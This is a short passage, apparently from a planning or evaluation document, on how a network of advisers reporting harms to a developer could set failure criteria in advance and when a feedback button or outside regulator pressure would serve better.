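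The network should decide beforehand what would count as failure. If the developer already knew about most of the cases and learned nothing new about the harm, the money would be better spent on a feedback button that people can find. If the reports were new and accurate but the developer changed nothing, more training for advisers would not help. The network would need a regulator or an outside coordinator to press the developer.
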